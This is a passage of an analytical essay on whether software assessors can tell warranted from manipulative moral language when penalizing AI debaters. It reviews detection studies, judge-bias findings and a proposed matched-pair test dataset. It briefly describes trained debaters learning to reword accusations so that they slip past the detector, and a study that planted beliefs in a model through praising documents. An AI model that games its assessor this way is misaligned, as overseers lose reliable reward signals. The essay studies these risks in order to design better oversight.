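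Telling the second row from the third would take about 1,800 judges, each reading one version, roughly five times as many as Liu and colleagues had. Even then, a supporter of the hospital could accept the second row and deny that 67% was an improvement on 55%, because the experiment would test whether judges use the word to track the facts, not how much those facts should count against 200 lives.

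## Whether software can tell manipulative outrage from warranted moral seriousness

A targeted penalty needs an assessor to estimate w, the probability that a debater's moral wording is warranted. Training takes thousands of debates, so the assessor would usually have to be software. Software finds moral words easily and is moderately good at recognizing when a speaker uses them to press a demand. So far there is little evidence that it can judge whether the facts of a case justify the wording, and the targeted penalty depends on that judgment.

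### Finding moral words

A program that searches for listed moral words, such as "betrayed" and "duty", will find every use of them. But it will also flag "the night nurse was on duty", which makes no moral claim, and miss "he signed the form for her while she was asleep", which probably makes one without using a moral word.

Language models can use context, but researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how well they do it. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (July 2025) tested Anthropic and OpenAI models on about 53,000 tweets and Reddit comments. Human annotators had marked which moral values each text expressed, under headings such as care/harm and loyalty/betrayal. The models missed many of these values. Under loyalty/betrayal, the heading most relevant to Debater A, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 54% of the Reddit comments and 68% of the tweets that annotators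 had marked, and GPT-4o-mini missed nearly 90% of each.

A month later, the same two researchers published a much more favourable result in *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025), which used the same two collections and a third, of news articles. This time Claude Sonnet 4 missed only 9% of the loyalty/betrayal comments on Reddit and 20% of the tweets. Across all headings, the models missed 19% of moral content on average, while human annotators missed 53%. The models wrongly flagged 16% of the remaining texts and the humans 10%.

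Most of the change probably comes from how the studies decided which labels were correct, though the prompts may have differed too. The July study counted a text as expressing loyalty if even one annotator had marked it, so a model that found no loyalty was scored as having missed it even when two of three annotators agreed with the model. The August study estimated how reliable each annotator was and gave less weight to a mark from only one annotator.

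The newer answer key also has a weakness, because Skorski and Landowska treated each language model as one more annotator when they estimated the right answers. The tweets and comments had three or four human annotations each on average, and the news passages had fewer than one and a half. With so few human labels, some of the models' apparent accuracy may come from their own labels counting towards the key.

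Some of the extra moral content the models found is also debatable. One Reddit comment, partly in capitals, asks why somebody hasn't called the police about a stolen cat. No annotator marked it as moral, but Claude Sonnet 4 marked it under three headings, including authority, because it appeals to the police. An independent expert sided with the models in most such cases, but a debater might reasonably object to losing points for mentioning the police.

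*Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) describes a small model trained to detect moral values in text. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a text that expresses a given value than to one that doesn't, was 0.91 on Reddit comments. On two kinds of text it hadn't trained on, the AUC was 0.73 for moral rules drawn from conversations with chatbots and 0.87 for 320 debate arguments. The 0.87 is encouraging for AI debate, but the model's F1 score on the same arguments was only 0.54. It was fairly good at ranking arguments by moral content and much worse at deciding which ones had it.

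### Finding moralization

To avoid penalizing neutral uses of moral words, software must distinguish them from moralization. Becker and colleagues built their corpus to study this difference. Each of its 11,503 German passages contains a word from their moral dictionary, but annotators classified only 18% of the passages in the training portion as moralizations. A detector that flagged every passage with a moral word would therefore be wrong about four times in five.

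The true share is probably higher than 18%. When three experts reviewed the test passages that annotators had first classified as neutral, they found 278 more moralizations, about two in five of the total now in the test set. Moralizations now make up 45% of that set. Nobody has yet reviewed the training passages this way.

Becker and colleagues then compared human labels with model labels on 150 test passages. Two student assistants labelled 23% and 24% of the passages as moralizations, and three experts averaged 38%. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged 59% across seven prompts. The models often flagged passages that merely reported or quoted words such as "duty", "right" and "wrong".

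The models' 59% is less excessive than it looks, because 73 of the 150 passages (49%) are moralizations according to the corpus's final labels. By that standard, the models' total was 10 percentage points too high, the experts' 11 too low and the students' about 25 too low. A detector could get the total right while flagging the wrong passages. Still, people who had worked on the project for longer found more moralizations, so part of the gap between students and models comes from how broadly each applied the term.

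This helps explain why models can miss much moral content in one study and see too much in another. In the July study, models missed the most when they had to name a particular value. When asked only whether a text had any moral content, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 15% to 18% of moral texts and wrongly flagged 33% to 37% of the others, which is much closer to the German result. The texts also differ. A tweet can express loyalty without using any moral word, which makes it easy to miss, while even the neutral German passages contain a moral word that could trigger a false alarm.

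The models also seem to depend on surface features. Becker and colleagues looked at passages that at least 80% of the models and at least 80% of the people labeled the same way. Of the passages labeled moralizing, 90% had five or more moral words and 71% had a modal verb such as "must", compared with 25% and 22% of those labeled neutral. The models most often missed a moralization because its demand was implicit, and they sometimes missed irony and figurative language.

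A detector's errors matter more in training than in a study of newspapers, because newspaper writers aren't trying to get past the detector. A debater might learn to replace "The hospital must apologize for betraying its patients" with "Forty families are still waiting for a letter from the hospital," which implies the same demand without the moral word or the "must." The detector will therefore probably make more errors on trained debaters than researchers measure on ordinary text.

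Giving the model a better definition helped more than anything else tested. With a minimal instruction, Cohere's Command A classified 55% of the test passages correctly. With detailed instructions based on the annotators' manual and a request to explain its reasoning, it classified 80% correctly. The average of its accuracy on moralizations and its accuracy on neutral passages was also 80%, which implies that it caught about 80% of the moralizations and wrongly flagged about 20% of the neutral passages. Adding examples to the prompt didn't reliably help. Much stronger models now exist and may do better, but the disagreement about what counts as moralization would remain.

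### What the error rates would do to a penalty

Suppose a somewhat worse detector catches 80% of moralizations and wrongly flags 30% of other passages. Among 1,000 passages like those in the training portion of the German corpus, 180 are moralizations and 820 are not. The detector flags 144 of the moralizations and 246 of the other passages, so only 37% of its 390 flags are correct.

The 37% depends heavily on how common moralizations are. If 45% of the passages were moralizations, as in the reviewed test set, the same detector would flag 525 passages, 360 of them correctly (69%). Debaters arguing about a moral question probably moralize more often than court reporters do, so false alarms about moralization might be a smaller problem in AI debate than they would be at 37%.

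A targeted penalty is meant to catch only unwarranted moral language, which could be rare. Suppose one accusation in ten is unwarranted, and an assessor penalizes 80% of unwarranted accusations and 30% of warranted ones. Of 1,000 accusations, it would penalize 80 unwarranted ones and 270 warranted ones, so 77% of the penalties would fall on debaters who described the case fairly. That share would rise as debaters learned to make fewer unwarranted accusations.

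Such an assessor could still be useful in training. What a debater learns depends on the average penalty for each kind of accusation, whatever share of the penalties are mistaken. At λ = 0.05, one flagged word in twenty carries a penalty of 0.25. The assessor catches unwarranted words 80% of the time, so the average penalty for one would be 0.20, compared with 0.075 for a warranted word. The debater would still have a reason to prefer accurate accusations. But the same assessor would be a poor choice for deciding a single debate, such as the one about a widow's complaint, where the penalty isn't averaged over thousands of cases.

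This defence holds only if the assessor's mistakes are random. If they mostly affect one kind of moral argument, the debaters will learn to avoid that kind.

### Judging whether outrage is warranted

Researchers have tried for several years to label emotion in arguments as excessive or deceptive. For *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation* (Ziegenbein, Lange and colleagues, 2023), three annotators checked 2,191 arguments from debate sites, question-and-answer forums and reviews for 14 kinds of inappropriate language. They called emotion excessive if it was "unnecessarily strong for the discussed issue" and deceptive if it was a trick "to win, derail, or end the discussion".

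The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.27 for excessive emotion and 0.36 for deceptive emotion, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three gave the same answer for 82% of the arguments in both cases, but mostly because they agreed that there was nothing wrong.

Ziegenbein and colleagues then trained a classifier that was nearly as good as an individual annotator at reproducing the combined labels. Its F1 scores were 0.69 for excessive emotion and 0.70 for deceptive emotion, compared with 0.73 and 0.77 for individual annotators. When the researchers hid the topic from the classifier, its scores hardly changed (0.68 and 0.70). They suggest that most arguments either reveal their topic or are inappropriate whatever the topic is.

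That result is a warning for a penalty on unwarranted language. A classifier that reads only the sentence "The hospital betrayed 40 patients" has to give it the same score whether or not the patients signed consent forms.

Later work has built on these labels. *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (2024) used the classifier to label another 49,417 arguments. The classifier marked 72% of them as inappropriate, compared with 54% in the original collection. (The label covers unclear and off-topic arguments as well as heated ones.) *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) then trained a model to edit arguments labeled inappropriate in the larger collection. Such systems may help forum moderators, who want readable and civil posts, but they aren't given the facts needed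 to check whether the anger in a post is warranted.

General-purpose models can have trouble even recognizing an appeal to emotion. In *ArgBench* (2026), Llama-3.3-70b misclassified one as a false dilemma, apparently because the argument contrasted two extreme options.

Chen and Eger came much closer to the right question in their 2026 study of justified emotional appeals, because their raters saw background information as well as the argument. They had language models rewrite the background information to vary how strong an appeal it would support. A rewrite could change how reliable a source was (a United Nations report might become an anonymous tweet), how large or likely a harm was, or how near it was in time or place. Other rewrites added emotion to neutral arguments at four levels of intensity.

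Chen and Eger then used GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 to predict the human ratings. The predictions matched the ratings only weakly and were especially poor on the criteria about emotion, such as whether its strength fitted the evidence. A designer therefore couldn't trust a cheap model's estimate of w. The result doesn't prove that software can't do the task, because neither model was among the strongest available.

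Human ratings are an uncertain standard too, because readers tend to see more outrage than writers report feeling. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, asked Twitter users how outraged they were when they wrote a recent post, and asked other people to judge that outrage from the posts. The readers systematically overestimated it, especially those who spent more time learning about politics on social media. The writers may have played down their anger, and an AI debater may have no anger to overestimate. But if raters read more anger into "betrayed" than it usually expresses, they will also tend to judge it disproportionate.

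Both people and software can also mistake a truthful account of a wrong for an offensive one. Lee, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online by humans and machines*, studied posts on a neighbourhood social network. Five widely used moderation systems, including then-recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described racism they had experienced, and so did human users. Rewording the platform's guidelines made people less likely to flag these posts, which suggests that an assessor's instructions matter. Descriptions of racism often contain ugly words because they describe ugly events, and an assessor that reacts to the words will penalize the person reporting the events.

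Moderation models have changed since then, but they have not necessarily become neutral. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, examined two datasets that developers use to train models for safety. One contained 157 claims of white superiority for models to refuse and no claims of Black superiority. They argue that such lopsided examples shift bias rather than remove it. When they asked Gemma-2-9b-it to rate how persuasive short claims were, it gave "Black people should be allowed to own property" 7 out of 7. It gave the same sentence about white people 1, saying that it perpetuated racism. A system with this bias might let through accurate accounts of racism that older systems blocked, but misjudge other accusations.

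### An assessor's own moral views

To avoid begging the question, an assessor has to set aside its own view of the hospital and assess only whether A's stated principle would justify the word "betrayed". Designers can tell a model to do this, but the model may not be able to.

Zahraei and colleagues tested whether 15 models could make a similar distinction, between agreeing with a claim and finding it persuasive. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" 1 out of 7 for persuasiveness. It gave "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" 6 out of 7 and praised its "reliance on evidence", although the sentence offers none. Human raters gave both sentences 1. On claims about harmful topics and misinformation, instructions to judge only the rhetoric didn't remove the bias, and in 35% to 43% of conditions they made it worse.

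Perhaps the models should rate true claims as more persuasive, such as the claim that bleach doesn't cure COVID-19. To avoid this problem, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained a small model on about a thousand documents praising him. Its rating for the bare sentence "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. Since Anvik doesn't exist, the model couldn't have become better informed about him.

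Asking a model to explain its ratings may not reveal the problem. Zahraei and colleagues examined explanations of high scores for claims made without evidence, and 88% of those explanations mentioned that evidence was missing. An assessor of moral language might similarly write that A's principle would justify "betrayed" and still set w at 0.3.

The bias also appeared when models judged debates. When two speeches had identical structure and the topic was a harmful stereotype, GPT-4o-mini scored the debater on the true side about 2 points higher. For some purposes, a judge should do this. But the debates were about claims generally agreed to be false or harmful, so we can't infer from them how large the bias would be on an open moral question.

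*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that people disagree about, including 143 moral dilemmas. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, often chose the neutral option when they answered the questions directly. They called a tie much less often when they compared an argument for each side. In debates, how often a judge called a tie rather than taking a side depended little on which models were arguing.

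A judge who picks a winner on an evenly balanced question isn't necessarily biased, because one side may have made the better argument. But if the verdict changes little whether the debaters are weaker or stronger, the judge's own leaning is a likely explanation.

Radharapu and colleagues report that judges often used utilitarian reasoning in moral dilemmas, for instance by favouring the option that saved more lives. One of their dilemmas asks whether a patient should undergo a procedure that would paralyse him but save four others from paralysis. In the hospital debate, an assessor that tends to favour the four would probably also give a lot of weight to the 200 lives that the secret trial saved. It would then set w too low for "betrayed", and the targeted penalty would favour B for much the same reason that a one-sided word list does.

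Having the assessor score each speech separately might reduce the problem. Models that scored arguments one at a time often gave equal marks to two well-written arguments. However, the results for moral dilemmas varied between models, and a mark for good writing doesn't measure whether an accusation fits the facts.

### The missing dataset

To find out whether software can assess warrant, researchers need passages that are equally heated but differ in whether the facts support them. The simplest way to get these is to keep the accusation exactly the same and change the case file:

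| Accusation | File that supports it | File that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "The hospital betrayed 40 patients." | The hospital enrolled them secretly. | All 40 signed forms that explained the trial. |
| "Stopping the trial would have cruelly cost 200 lives." | No other treatment existed. | An equally good drug was already on sale. |

The assessor would estimate w for both files, and it would get the pair right if its estimate was higher for the file that supports the accusation. A detector that responds only to heated language would give both files the same score and get no pairs right, while guessing would get half right. About 200 pairs would usually be enough to tell an assessor that gets 60% right from one that guesses, though a designer should want far better than 60% before using an assessor in training.

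The second accusation is meant to reveal the assessor's moral views. An assessor that favours good outcomes might do well on accusations about wasted lives and badly on accusations about broken trust. If researchers reported only an average, it could hide this difference.

Chen and Eger's collection comes closest to this. It pairs some arguments with several backgrounds, but these are designed to differ in how serious or well documented the situation is, not in whether anyone did wrong. That suits appeals to fear better than accusations. The right answers also come from people's ratings, which may reflect the raters' own opinions of the topic. Changing a fact, such as whether someone consented, gives an answer that doesn't depend on the raters.

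Researchers would also have to repeat the test after training debaters against the assessor. An assessor that does well on ordinary accusations could still fail on wording that debaters have learned will get past it.

Matched files can show whether an assessor notices that the facts contradict an accusation. They are less useful for testing whether an assessor can tell if a word is disproportionate, such as "atrocity" for a secret trial that killed one man, because no single fact settles that. Researchers would have to ask people whether the word is too strong, and should also ask how they judge the hospital. If those who side with the hospital consistently call the word excessive and the others don't, the ratings would reflect the moral disagreement, and software would have no agreed value of w to learn from them.
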